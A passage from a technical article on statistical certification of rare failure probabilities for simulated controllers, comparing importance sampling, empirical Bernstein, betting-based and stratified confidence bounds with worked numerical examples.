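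The efficiency comes partly from how they calculate P. For a system that always gives the same result from the same start, they evaluate the fitted model, instead of the simulator, on a grid of 500 × 500 points. If the model misses a region of failures, the estimate misses it too, and a finer grid won't help. Dietrich and colleagues use the model only to decide where to run the simulator. This seems better for certification, because a bad model leads to extra runs but doesn't invalidate the bound.

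### Methods that need a graded danger score

If the simulator also reports how close each run came to failing, for instance the smallest gap, the search can approach the failures in stages. The cross-entropy method chooses, from a family of distributions such as mixtures of Gaussians, the member closest to μ* in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The tester approximates this member by fitting the family to weighted failing samples. Since the first batch usually contains no failures, the tester first fits the family to the most dangerous tenth or so of the runs, draws a new batch from the fitted distribution, and repeats until the batch reaches the real failures.

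*Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) builds on an improved version of the cross-entropy method that learns from the whole batch. The improved version replaces the sharp boundary between pass and fail with a gradual transition, which it makes steeper each round. The paper's "safe" variant draws early batches from a heavy-tailed distribution, which reaches far from the centre, and uses a penalty to remove unneeded components from a mixture that starts with 20.

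One test used a function with three failure regions, one of which is easy to overlook because the danger score changes abruptly near it. In the rarest case, the safe variant's average estimate was off by 8%. The improved version without the safe variant's changes missed the third region, so it was off by 24% with three components and 31% with six. On a simulated heat-conduction problem, the safe variant estimated a probability of about 4.7×10⁻⁷ with a typical spread of 3.5%, using batches of 1,000 runs and three or four rounds.

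However, this method is not "safe" in the sense that a defensive mixture is, because the heavy-tailed share shrinks towards zero by the last round and the final proposal has no guaranteed limit on its weights. A tester who wants a certificate could use the fitted distribution as the surrogate in a defensive mixture with the nominal distribution.

Subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting, also lowers a danger threshold in stages, but it calculates P as the product of the fractions of samples that pass each threshold. If one in ten passes at each stage, six stages give a P of one in a million. At a thousand runs per stage, that takes about 6,000 runs. However, a Markov chain generates the samples for each later stage from those that passed the previous threshold, so the samples are dependent and a bound for independent runs does not apply to them.

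Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, combine the falling thresholds with several proposals that adapt separately, so that one failure region cannot attract all the samples. They tested this on the same three-region function as Gao and Karniadakis, with P at 0.35%. With four proposals and 200 samples from each per round, their typical error was 3.7%, compared with 52% for a cross-entropy method with the same number of proposals. The safe variant of Gao and Karniadakis had a spread of 4.6% in this setting, so the two new methods perform similarly.

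Neither approach suits a black box that returns only a label. Moss and colleagues rule out cross-entropy for this reason, along with Deep-PrAE, which uses a neural network to outline the failure region.

### Straightening out the space first

Failure regions can be long, curved or split in two, which makes them hard to cover with Gaussians or ellipsoids. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) search in different coordinates. They use a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a reversible mapping between a complicated distribution and a simple one, usually a standard normal. The researchers train the flow on simulated outcomes, map examples of failures into the simple "latent" space and enclose them in the smallest possible ellipsoid. The cross-entropy method then uses distance from the ellipsoid as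 a graded danger score. The density can still be computed because the flow also gives the factor by which it stretches or compresses the space around each point.

| System | Variables | Reference P | Error in latent space | Error in original space | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot | 3 | 0.72% | +46% | −92% | 100,000 |
| Cornering racecar | 8 | 0.62% | −4% | −96% | 500,000 |
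| F-16 avoiding the ground | 12 | 0.43% | −61% | −100% | 1,000,000 |

The latent space is clearly better, but using it requires a large number of training runs, which are easy to overlook. Counting the failures among the racecar's 500,000 training runs would have given P to within about 2%, and doing the same for the other two systems would have given errors of about 4% and 2%. Kruse and colleagues point out that one trained flow can serve for many definitions of failure, which could justify the training runs. The flow also describes outcomes, whereas a test of initial conditions already has a nominal distribution with a known formula.

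### Why the number of variables matters

| Method | Information it needs | Number of variables | Proposal density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process and polytope | Pass or fail | A few | One divided by the volume |
| Kernel density estimate | Pass or fail, with failures in a plain sample | One in the cruise-control test | Sum of kernels |
| Bayesian safety validation | Pass or fail | Two in the runway test | Easy to compute on a grid |
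| Cross-entropy | Graded score | Up to 20 in tests of the safe variant | Known formula |
| Subset simulation | Graded score | Can be large | None |
| Latent-space sampling | Many simulated outcomes and a failure region | Up to 12 in tests | Computable through the flow |

The Gaussian process is the first part of Dietrich and colleagues' search to work less well as variables are added. If one run gives information about a tenth of the range of each variable, covering the candidate set takes about 100 runs with two variables and a million with six. The computing time for an exact fit grows with the cube of the number of runs, so a thousand times as many runs take a billion times as long. Bryan and colleagues searched over seven cosmological parameters by predicting each point only from its nearest neighbours. They still made several hundred thousand runs, in addition to the several hundred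 thousand they already had.

The polytope has a similar problem, because small errors in each direction multiply. A set that is 20% too wide in every direction has 1.4 times the correct volume with two variables, but nearly nine times with twelve. One that is 5% too narrow in every direction still covers 90% of a two-dimensional box, but only 54% of a twelve-dimensional one. Computing the hull and its volume also becomes much harder as the number of variables grows.

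A cruise-control test with a gap and two speeds stays well within these limits. A system with more variables may too, if only a few of them decide the outcome. The quadrotor that Dietrich and colleagues tested has twelve variables, but its specification concerns only height, so they built F in two dimensions. The failures were scattered across the other ten dimensions, and F missed some of them. When the danger comes from a long sequence of disturbances, such as another driver's choices at every moment, there are far more variables, so testers need other kinds of proposals.

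## Turning weighted samples into a confidence bound

Once the search has fixed the proposal, the tester draws N new initial conditions, runs the simulator from each and averages the weighted losses Z. The tester then adds a margin to this average, Z̄, to get an upper bound on P at confidence level 1−β. The earlier gap example shows how large a margin different bounds add. With N = 10,000 and β = 0.05, a typical campaign produces 2,505 failures, each with a weight of 1/250.5, and Z̄ is 0.0010.

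### Why the binomial bound no longer applies

The binomial bound requires each run to count as 0 or 1. Dietrich and colleagues point out that weighted runs don't meet this requirement, because Z can take any value between 0 and W_max. Putting the raw count of 2,505 into the formula gives a bound of about 26% on the failure rate under the proposal, not on P. Putting in the weighted total of 10 failures in 10,000 runs gives 0.0017, which is plausible but has no guarantee.

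Suppose the surrogate misses every failure, α is 0.5 and P is 1.1%. Only half of the runs come from the nominal distribution, so each run fails with probability 0.55%, and a campaign of 300 runs has a 19% chance of seeing no failures. The rule for plain sampling would then certify that P is at most 1%, so it would be wrong almost four times as often as the 5% allowed.

The tester can fix this if the nominal and surrogate distributions are both uniform, because the weights then take only two values. The tester counts failures inside and outside the failure-prone set F separately, computes a binomial bound for each at error β/2, multiplies each bound by its weight and adds the results. This gives 0.0018 in the gap example. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compares a similar split into groups with a single bound on the weighted results, and finds that neither is better in every case.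 With a Gaussian nominal distribution, nearly every run has a different weight, so a general method has to bound the mean of Z directly.

### From the range to the variance

Three inequalities lead to the bound of Dietrich and colleagues. All of them concern a quantity X between 0 and 1, with the average X̄ over N independent draws, and each holds with probability at least 1−β. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, set them side by side. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range:

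E[X] ≤ X̄ + √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

To apply it to Z, the tester divides Z by W_max, then multiplies the resulting bound by W_max. In the gap example, where W_max is 2, the margin above Z̄ is 0.024, or 24 times P. The margin is this wide because it has to cover even the most variable quantity between 0 and 2, which is 0 half the time and 2 the other half.

Bernstein's inequality also uses the true variance σ²:

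E[X] ≤ X̄ + √(2σ² ln(1/β)/N) + ln(1/β)/(3N)

Maurer and Pontil attribute this form to Bennett, who proved a closely related result. The middle term resembles the margin of a normal approximation. The last term accounts for rare large values and shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N. In the gap example, the whole margin is only 0.00024.

The tester doesn't know σ², however. Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, warn that simply substituting the sample variance V does not always give a valid interval, since V can also be too low by luck. Maurer and Pontil therefore proved a separate bound on the standard deviation:

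σ ≤ √V + √(2 ln(1/β)/(N−1))

They allow each of the two inequalities an error of β/2, so that the chance of either failing is at most β, and substitute this bound for σ in Bernstein's. The extra piece of σ contributes at most 2 ln(2/β)/(N−1). Bernstein's last term adds a third of ln(2/β)/N, and since 2 + 1/3 = 7/3, the result is the empirical Bernstein bound:

E[X] ≤ X̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N−1))

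Six-sevenths of the last term is therefore there because the variance is unknown. In *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) derived tighter bounds on the variance itself. They also mention that, for large N, dividing β unevenly between the two inequalities makes the square-root term as small as it would be if σ² were known.

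### The bound for weighted losses

To get their theorem, Dietrich and colleagues set X = Z/W_max, which lies between 0 and 1 because no weight exceeds W_max. Its mean is P/W_max and its sample variance is V/W_max², where V now stands for the sample variance of Z:

V = Σ (Z_i − Z̄)² / (N−1)

Substituting these and multiplying through by W_max gives

P ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 W_max ln(2/β)/(3(N−1)).

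W_max cancels in the square root but remains in the last term, the range term. (This is the formula at the end of their proof. The theorem as printed extends the square root over both terms, which would give about 0.06 in the gap example.)

In the gap example V is about 3.0×10⁻⁶ and ln(2/β) is 3.69, so the bound is

0.0010 + 0.00005 + 0.0017 = 0.0028.

Nearly all the margin comes from the range term. Dietrich and colleagues say that the margin shrinks as 1/N in the ideal limit where the proposal matches the failure region and the variance approaches zero. A defensive mixture never reaches that limit, because its nominal share keeps the variance above zero, but the square-root term can stay negligible for many runs. In the gap example, it overtakes the range term only after about 13 million runs. Raising the confidence level also widens the margin more than it would in a normal approximation,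 because the range term grows in proportion to ln(2/β), not its square root. At 99.9%, the level DNV uses as an example, the bound rises to 0.0046.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) had already used this rescaling in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* to predict the performance of a new decision rule from records of an old one. On a standard control problem, the largest weighted result among 100,000 trials was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion. The weighted results averaged 0.191, and the empirical Bernstein inequality gave a lower bound of −129,703 for a quantity that cannot be negative. Thomas and colleagues raised the bound to 0.154 by capping the results at a threshold.

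Clipping large values can only lower the mean. This is safe for a lower bound on performance, but it can make an upper bound on failure probability too low. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* also cautions that clipping the weights biases the estimate, which the analysis must then account for. Clipping is unnecessary with a defensive mixture.

### What the range term pays for

The range term is necessary even though every failure in the typical campaign had a weight of only 1/250.5, because the bound must also hold for controllers with failures that the search missed. Those failures have heavy weights, which may not have appeared in the samples yet.

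The earlier pocket of failures, at gaps between 0.5 and 0.5005, raises P to 0.0015. In 8% of campaigns of 10,000 runs, no run lands in that pocket. Without the range term, the bound in those campaigns would be about 0.00105, which is below P, so the bound would be wrong at least 8% of the time when the tester had asked for no more than 5%.

A similar calculation shows how much allowance is unavoidable. When α is 0.5, a pocket outside F with nominal probability u receives each run with probability u/2. The probability that all N runs miss it is about e^(−Nu/2), which exceeds 5% if u is below 0.0006. Any bound that is valid at 95% for every controller must allow for such a pocket, so the bound after a campaign like this one cannot be much below 0.0016. In general, the unavoidable allowance is about W_max ln(1/β)/N. The range term of the empirical Bernstein bound is nearly three times this allowance.

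Some known limit on Z is essential. Jain and colleagues cite a theorem by Bahadur and Savage that applies when no limit is known. Under that theorem, if a procedure's interval contains the true mean with 95% probability whatever the distribution, it must also contain every other number with at least 95% probability, which makes it useless.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives bounds that need no limit on the weights. The weighted results are never negative, which is enough for a lower bound on their mean. A tester could use such a method to bound the probability of passing, 1−P, from below, but this works badly when failures are rare. In the gap example, about half of the runs are passes with a weight of 2 and the rest contribute almost nothing, so after 10,000 runs the estimate of 1−P has a standard error of 0.01, which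 is ten times P.

### When the guarantee holds

The theorem assumes that the tester fixes the proposal before the first test run and draws every initial condition from it independently. The search runs can't count towards N. Most of them started from the point with the lowest Straddle score, so they were not random draws from μ_p and have no meaningful weight. For the same reason, Waudby-Smith and colleagues exclude data from any rule whose choice is fully determined by past data. The tester also can't redraw F around the failures seen in the test and then recalculate the weights, because the runs came from the old proposal.

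Maurer and Pontil's proof requires independence but not identical distributions, so it also covers Hesterberg's design, which draws a fixed number of runs from each part of the mixture.

As with the binomial bound, the tester must fix N in advance. Trying several proposals or values of α and reporting the lowest bound also invalidates the guarantee, unless the tester divides β by the number of attempts. With five proposals at the same α, each bound needs 99% confidence, and the bound in the gap example rises from 0.0028 to 0.0035. Alternatively, the tester can choose on separate data. Thomas and colleagues chose their cut-off threshold using a twentieth of their data and computed the bound from the rest, and the same split would work for choosing α.

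The volume of F must be correct, because the weights depend on it. If the tester's figure is 20% too small, the computed surrogate density is 25% too high. The weights in F are then 20% too low, and so is the estimate in the gap example. More runs would not reveal the mistake.

The simulator may be random, for instance because of sensor noise or gusts of wind, so the same initial condition can pass on one run and fail on the next. The proof still works if the disturbances are drawn independently for every run, with P averaged over them as well as over initial conditions. If all runs share one recorded sequence of gusts, the bound applies only to that sequence.

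### Betting against a failure probability

A newer family of bounds comes close to the unavoidable allowance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive it from a game. Suppose someone claims that the failure probability is m. A sceptic who thinks it is lower starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each run that Z will be below m. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so the sceptic cannot expect to profit. If the capital grows twentyfold, we can reject the claim at 95% confidence.

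In the simplest version, each run multiplies the capital by 1 + (m − Z_i)/W_max. A pass raises it slightly, and a failure with the maximum weight wipes out almost all of it. After N runs the capital is

K(m) = ∏ (1 + (m − Z_i)/W_max),

and the upper bound on P is the smallest m for which K(m) is at least 1/β.

The proof uses the case m = P. No factor is then negative, because Z_i never exceeds W_max, and each factor has mean 1, because Z_i has mean P. The runs are independent, so the product K(P) also has mean 1. By Markov's inequality, K(P) reaches 1/β with probability at most β. Since K(m) increases with m, the bound can be P or lower only if K(P) has reached 1/β. The bound therefore lies above P with probability at least 1−β.

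For small m and Z_i, ln K(m) is close to N(m − Z̄)/W_max. Setting this equal to ln(1/β) gives

m ≈ Z̄ + W_max ln(1/β)/N,

which is 0.0010 + 0.0006 = 0.0016 in the gap example. The margin is a third of that of the empirical Bernstein bound, and it matches the allowance that no valid method can avoid.

This version does badly, however, when heavy weights do appear. With the pocket present, two or three of the 10,000 runs typically start in it. Each of those failures multiplies the capital by m/2, which is about 0.002, and the remaining runs have to make up the loss. A sceptic who stakes only half as much, using the factor 1 + (m − Z_i)/(2W_max), loses about half the capital each time:

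| Bound | No failure outside F | Two failures outside F |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.0255 | 0.0259 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0028 | 0.0039 |
| Betting, full stake | 0.0016 | 0.0041 |
| Betting, half stake | 0.0022 | 0.0028 |

In this example the half stake seems the better choice for a tester who doubts the search. It beats the empirical Bernstein bound in both columns. The tester has to choose the stake before seeing the results, because picking the lower of two bounds afterwards would again require dividing β.

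The stake can also change during the test, provided that each choice uses only earlier runs. The proof still holds because, given those runs, the next factor has a mean of 1 whatever the stake. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend setting the stake higher when the estimated variance is lower. In their simulations, the resulting intervals were much narrower than those of Hoeffding or of Maurer and Pontil.

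*STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) improves the betting strategy for a test with a fixed N. Before every run, the stake is recalculated from the number of runs left and the factor by which the capital still has to grow. Betting stops once the capital reaches 1/β, since further losses could only undo the result. Voráček and Orabona proved that the width of their interval is the best possible up to a factor that tends to 1 as N grows. When all the weights are small, recalculating can hardly improve on the full stake, which is already at the limit. It can help more after a heavy failure, when a fixed stake may no longer suit the remaining capital.

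Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, combines betting with the same defensive mixture to test whether simplified versions of neural networks behave like the originals. Under plain sampling, certifying that one compressed image classifier agreed with the original in at least 90% of tests took 64 runs with betting and 1,141 with a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. Using a defensive mixture with α = 0.3 raised the betting figure from 64 runs to 131. The classifier's estimated disagreement rate was 1%, far below the permitted 10%, so a targeted proposal could offer little benefit. Asiaee found such proposals more useful for discovering failures than for certifying networks that were already accurate.

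### Stopping when the bound is low enough

Markov's inequality covers the capital only at the end of the test. But if the claim m = P is true, the expected capital after the next run always equals the current capital, which makes the capital a martingale, and a stronger result applies. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/β is at most β, however long the test runs. The bounds computed after each run therefore form a confidence sequence, meaning that with probability at least 1−β they are all above P.

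A tester can then watch the bound during the test and stop as soon as it is low enough. In the original gap example, someone who needs to certify a P of at most 0.2% could usually stop after about 6,000 runs. If the bound is still too high at that point, the tester can continue without weakening the guarantee. Repeated checks with the binomial bound gave an unacceptable controller extra chances to pass, but with a 95% confidence sequence, such a controller has at most a 5% chance of ever passing.

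With a fixed stake, this freedom does not widen the bound, because the formula is the same as for a single check at the end. Other bounds become wider. To make Hoeffding's inequality valid after every run, Asiaee gives run n an error allowance proportional to 1/n², so that all the allowances add up to β. In the gap example, this raises the margin after 10,000 runs from 0.024 to 0.067.

The proposal may also change during the test. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) applied betting to weighted data early on. Both Asiaee and Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow the sampling rule to depend on all earlier results, provided it is fixed before the next draw. The mean of the next Z is P under any proposal that covers all the failures, so the game stays fair. A tester who discovers the pocket at 0.5 halfway through can extend F to include it, direct more runs there and keep the data already collected,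 as long as the nominal share keeps the weights below the same W_max. With the bound of Dietrich and colleagues, the tester would have to restart the test.

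## How small a failure probability the bound can certify

Weighted runs can give a larger upper bound on the failure probability than a simple count of failures in plain runs. In the gap example, where P is 0.001, 10,000 plain runs typically produce 10 failures, which gives a binomial bound of 0.0017 at 95% confidence. The same number of weighted runs gives an empirical Bernstein bound of 0.0028. After a million runs, the weighted bound is smaller, at 0.00102 compared with 0.00105 for counting.

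### Where the two bounds cross

The margins are easier to compare after multiplying each by N, which turns it into a number of failures. For the binomial bound, the margin is then about z√(NP), where z is 1.645 at 95% confidence. It grows as the test gets longer. For the empirical Bernstein bound, most of the margin is the range term, which becomes 7 W_max ln(2/β)/3. With α = 0.5 this is 17.2 failures, however long the test is. The two are equal when

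NP = [7 W_max ln(2/β) / (3z)]² ≈ 110.

The weighted bound therefore becomes better at about 110,000 runs, when about 110 failures would be expected from plain sampling. This calculation leaves out the square-root term of the weighted bound and a small correction to the binomial bound. At that number of runs, each amounts to about 1.6 failures, so they cancel. If P is much smaller, the square-root term becomes negligible and the weighted bound becomes better at about 90 expected failures. For a P of one in a million, that is about 90 million runs.

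The crossing grows roughly with the square of W_max, so it depends heavily on α. It also depends on which bound the tester applies to the weighted losses. In the gap example, weighted runs start to beat counting after about this many runs:

| Bound on the weighted losses | α = 0.15 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein | 39,000 | 110,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Betting, half stake | 10,000 | 39,000 | 1,300,000 |
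| Betting, full stake | under 1,000 | 6,500 | 300,000 |

A high α gives the most precise estimate when the search has gone well, but it makes the certificate worse. Lowering α helps only up to a point, because the surrogate eventually gets too few runs. The empirical Bernstein crossing is lowest, at about 38,000 runs, when α is near 0.1.

The betting bounds cross much earlier because their margins are smaller. Their figures assume that no failure outside F turns up.

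If the controller never fails, importance sampling always gives a looser bound than plain sampling. All the weighted losses are zero, and with α = 0.5 the empirical Bernstein bound is 17.2/N and the full-stake betting bound is 6/N, while the binomial bound for plain sampling is 3/N. Certifying a failure probability of at most one in a million therefore takes about 17 million, 6 million and 3 million runs respectively.

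For a controller that does fail sometimes, the answer depends on how close P is to the threshold. The next table gives the number of runs needed in the gap example with α = 0.5, if the observed failure rate happens to equal P:

| Threshold to certify | Counting | Empirical Bernstein | Betting, full stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 6,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.0011 | 300,000 | 190,000 | 60,000 |
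| 0.00101 | 27 million | 2.5 million | 650,000 |

Importance sampling gains nothing when the threshold is twice the failure probability P. If the threshold is only 1% above P, the empirical Bernstein bound with importance sampling needs a tenth of the runs that counting failures under plain sampling does, and the betting bound needs about a fortieth. Importance sampling is therefore most useful when a controller is known to fail and the frequency of its failures must be estimated precisely. Plain sampling works as well or better when the certifier expects the controller's failure probability to be far below the threshold.

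### A limit that no proposal can avoid

A better proposal or a tighter bound could improve on these figures, but only so far. Suppose a tester wants to certify that P is below ε, without assuming anything about where failures lie. Divide the candidate set into 1/ε cells, each with nominal probability ε. The proposal's probabilities for these cells add up to 1, so at least one cell receives no more than a fraction ε of the draws. The chance that all N runs miss that cell is at least

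(1−ε)^N.

Now compare two controllers. One never fails, and the other fails whenever it starts in the neglected cell, so its failure probability is ε. If every run misses the cell, the two produce exactly the same results. A procedure that always certifies the flawless controller after N runs will therefore also certify the faulty one with probability at least (1−ε)^N. At confidence 1−β that probability can't exceed β, which requires

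N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1−ε)) ≈ ln(1/β)/ε.

At 95% confidence, this limit is the familiar figure of about 3/ε runs. Plain sampling reaches the limit exactly, since its bound after N runs without a failure is the ε that solves (1−ε)^N = β. No fixed proposal can do better for a controller that never fails.

The same argument applies to a controller with known failures. In the gap example, no valid bound can be much below 0.0016 after 10,000 runs with α = 0.5. For an arbitrary proposal, the limit is 0.0013, which is 0.001 for the failures in F plus 0.0003 for possible failures elsewhere that nobody has located. Importance sampling can estimate the first number very precisely, but the second is the same as under plain sampling.

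Beh and colleagues show that importance sampling can fail where plain sampling succeeds if the proposal concentrates on the wrong place, making q, the probability that a draw from it lands in the failure region, negligible compared with P. If P is one in 10,000 and q is one in a million, 100,000 runs of plain sampling produce 10 failures on average. The same number of importance sampling runs has a 90% chance of producing none, which makes the estimate of P zero. A defensive mixture prevents an error this severe because it keeps q at or above (1−α)P.

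The limit still holds if the tester uses the results of earlier runs to choose each new one, as the search with a Gaussian process does. A different set of faulty controllers shows this. Suppose the candidate set is divided into a vast number of tiny cells of equal nominal probability, and each cell fails independently with probability ε. P is then very close to ε. Whatever the earlier runs showed, a run from an untested cell fails with probability ε, and a second run from the same cell adds no information. All N runs therefore pass with probability at least (1−ε)^N. This is an average over the random controllers, so at least one particular controller passes all N runs with at least that probability. N includes the search runs as well as the test runs.

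*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for AI models whose unsafe behaviour depends on a hidden context. If the number of tests multiplied by the probability of the dangerous context is of order one, black-box testing can't determine whether the model is safe, even when the tests are chosen adaptively. The proof also averages over random cases, a method known as Yao's principle.

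Controllers that fail in tiny, scattered regions of starting conditions are artificial, and a Gaussian process search would rule them out because it is based on the assumption that neighbouring starting conditions lead to similar outcomes. This assumption is often reasonable, but a certificate that relied on it would hold only if it were true. The bounds discussed so far hold for any controller.

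Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) raise a more serious objection to worrying about failures the search has missed. They argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that a proposal aimed only at the most likely failure region is often good enough. In one example, they estimate the probability that a sum of random terms is extreme in either direction. With 10 terms, the less likely direction contributed 0.8% of the total probability. With 30 terms, it contributed about two parts in a million. None of 10 million draws from the proposal landed there, yet ignoring it hardly changed the answer. The high variance that theorists worry about came from draws that almost never occurred in a test of realistic length.

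This works because the nominal distribution has light tails, meaning its density falls off very quickly away from the centre. As failures become rarer, the nearest failure region therefore accounts for a growing share of the failure probability. That share can grow slowly, though. In a random-walk example, the secondary regions still held 15% of the failure probability when the total was below one in 10 million. In the cruise-control gap example, the nominal distribution is uniform, so a distant pocket is just as likely as a nearby one of the same size. Bai and colleagues present their approach as a complement to the usual criteria, for problems where finding every region is infeasible, and caution that it can underestimate P.

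For certification, the objection seems only to restate the assumption the limit excludes. A tester who knows that the main region dominates can use that knowledge, but a black box does not supply it. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems* warns that importance sampling on black boxes can produce dangerous underestimates that diagnostics miss. Certifying a much smaller P with the same number of runs requires extra information, such as a proof that part of the candidate set is safe.

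### How fast the bound shrinks

Dietrich and colleagues compare their bound's 1/N rate in the ideal limit with the 1/√N rate of standard Monte Carlo. At the 1/N rate, ten times as many runs would shrink the margin tenfold instead of about threefold. The two rates appear as slopes of −1 and −0.5 on a log-log plot, close to the slopes the team measured for cruise control.

For the weighted bound, the slope is −1 only while the range term dominates the square-root term. Setting the two terms equal, and treating N−1 as N, gives

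N = 49 W_max² ln(2/β) / (18V),

which is about 13 million in the gap example. The slope changes gradually around that point:

| Runs | Margin | Share due to the range term | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 97% | −0.99 |
| 1 million | 0.000022 | 79% | −0.89 |
| 13 million | 0.0000026 | 50% | −0.75 |
| 1 billion | 0.00000017 | 10% | −0.55 |

A perfect surrogate would delay the change until about 40 million runs, but would not prevent it. The delay is longer for rarer failures, because with a perfect surrogate V is proportional to P². For a P of one in a million, the slope would stay near −1 for longer than anyone could test. In that sense, the claim of a 1/N rate fairly describes what testers will see.

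The slope is −1 because the range term is much larger than the actual noise in the estimate, so the steep slope does not mean that the bound is tight. After 10,000 runs in the gap example, the standard error of the estimate is 0.000017, and the margin is about 100 times that. The bound falls steeply because this excess shrinks quickly with more runs. While the excess remains, a better search hardly helps. Replacing the surrogate on F with a perfect one would lower the bound after 10,000 runs by only 0.00002.

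Counting also has a slope of −1 at first, because the binomial bound is 3/N until a run fails. The slope flattens towards −0.5 once failures appear regularly. A fair comparison therefore depends on the size of the margins as well as their slopes. In the gap example, the weighted bound falls faster than the binomial bound between 10,000 and 110,000 runs but is still higher.

Could a tester keep the 1/N rate by raising α as the test gets longer? V would fall towards zero, but W_max would grow without limit. Let u = 1−α be the nominal share. With a perfect surrogate and small u, V is about P²u and W_max is 1/u, so the margin is roughly

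P√(2u ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3uN).

A smaller u reduces the first term and increases the second. The best u is proportional to N^(−1/3), and both terms then shrink as N^(−2/3). This is faster than 1/√N but slower than 1/N, even with a perfect surrogate and the best α for each test length.

Betting removes most of the excess margin but doesn't give a permanent 1/N rate either. With a full stake, the margin is about

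W_max ln(1/β)/N + V/(2W_max).

The second term does not shrink. It is less than one in a million in the gap example and only becomes important after several million runs, when the tester should be using a smaller stake. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, analysed the betting intervals of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which adjust the stake. They compared the limits of the interval widths, multiplied by √N, as tests become very long. By this measure, the betting interval was narrower than existing empirical Bernstein intervals. Its width also came within a constant factor and a logarithmic term of the narrowest that any method could achieve.

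### Separate bounds inside and outside the failure-prone set

In the gap example, half of all runs start in F when α is 0.5. That is far more than the estimate needs, and it leaves only half the runs to rule out failures outside F. The tester can instead use stratified sampling, which means choosing how many runs to make in each region and bounding the failure probability in each one separately.

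Let p be the nominal probability of F, P_F the failure probability of a run that starts in F, and P_R the failure probability of a run that starts in the rest of the candidate set. Then

P = p P_F + (1−p) P_R.

The tester draws a fixed number of starts from the nominal distribution restricted to each region, computes a binomial bound with an error of β/2 for each, and combines the two bounds with the formula. The earlier split of a mixture's runs, which gave 0.0018 in the gap example, bounded each region the same way.

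In the gap example, p is 0.002. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 runs start in F and the other 9,000 outside. About 500 runs in F fail, and the bound on P_F is 0.53. No run outside F fails, and the bound on P_R is ln(2/0.05)/9,000, or 0.00041. Together they give

0.002 × 0.53 + 0.998 × 0.00041 = 0.0015.

This bound is lower than any of the others for 10,000 runs, and not far above the limit of 0.0013. The split of runs is close to the best one. Moving another 1,000 runs from outside F to inside would reduce the first term slightly but increase the second by more. The tester can lower the bound slightly by dividing β unevenly, since the outside region contributes most of the margin. Giving that region nine-tenths of β lowers the bound to 0.0014.

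The method also holds up well if the search has missed the pocket of failures at 0.5, which raises P to 0.0015. The table compares typical bounds at 95% confidence, with α = 0.5 for the weighted methods and a tenth of the runs in F for the separate bounds:

| Method | 10,000 runs | 10,000 runs with the missed pocket | 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.0017 | 0.0023 | 0.00105 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0028 | 0.0039 | 0.00102 |
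| Betting, full stake | 0.0016 | 0.0041 | 0.00101 |
| Betting, half stake | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.00101 |
| Separate bounds | 0.0015 | 0.0022 | 0.00101 |

With the pocket, the 9,000 outside runs include four or five failures. The table uses four. A fifth would raise the bound to 0.0024, about the same as counting gives, so a poor search does very little harm. It does more harm to the weighted methods because each pocket failure has a weight of 2 and fewer runs start outside F.

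Separate binomial bounds also work when the nominal distribution isn't uniform. Inside each region the starts follow the nominal distribution, so every run counts as 0 or 1 and needs no individual weight. To draw starts this way, the tester can pick points uniformly in F and keep each with a probability proportional to its nominal density. The tester also needs p, which may have no simple formula for a Gaussian distribution, but can estimate it very accurately from random draws without running the simulator. Ray and Thakkar (2026) show in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* how to add the remaining uncertainty in this estimate to the final interval.

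Their framework allows many regions, each with its own share of the permitted error. This suits scattered failures, for which the search may return several polytopes. Each extra region loosens the bound, however. Dividing β equally among five regions instead of two raises the logarithm in the bound for a clean region from 3.7 to 4.6. The tester must still fix the regions and the numbers of runs before the test.

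The number of runs outside F should depend on the threshold, not on the usual rule for dividing runs between regions. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) explains that the estimate has the lowest variance when each region's share of the runs is proportional to its probability multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. If nothing outside F ever fails, the standard deviation there is zero and the rule puts every run in F. The estimate is then as precise as possible, but the tester has no evidence about 99.8% of the candidate set and can't certify anything below 0.998. With the missed pocket, the same rule would put about 96% of the runs outside F. A tester who has seen no failures there can't tell which case applies, so can't use the rule to choose the number of outside runs. Limiting the outside region's contribution to one in a million, with half of a 5% error allowance,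 takes about 3.7 million runs there without a failure.

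## Certificates that use knowledge of the system

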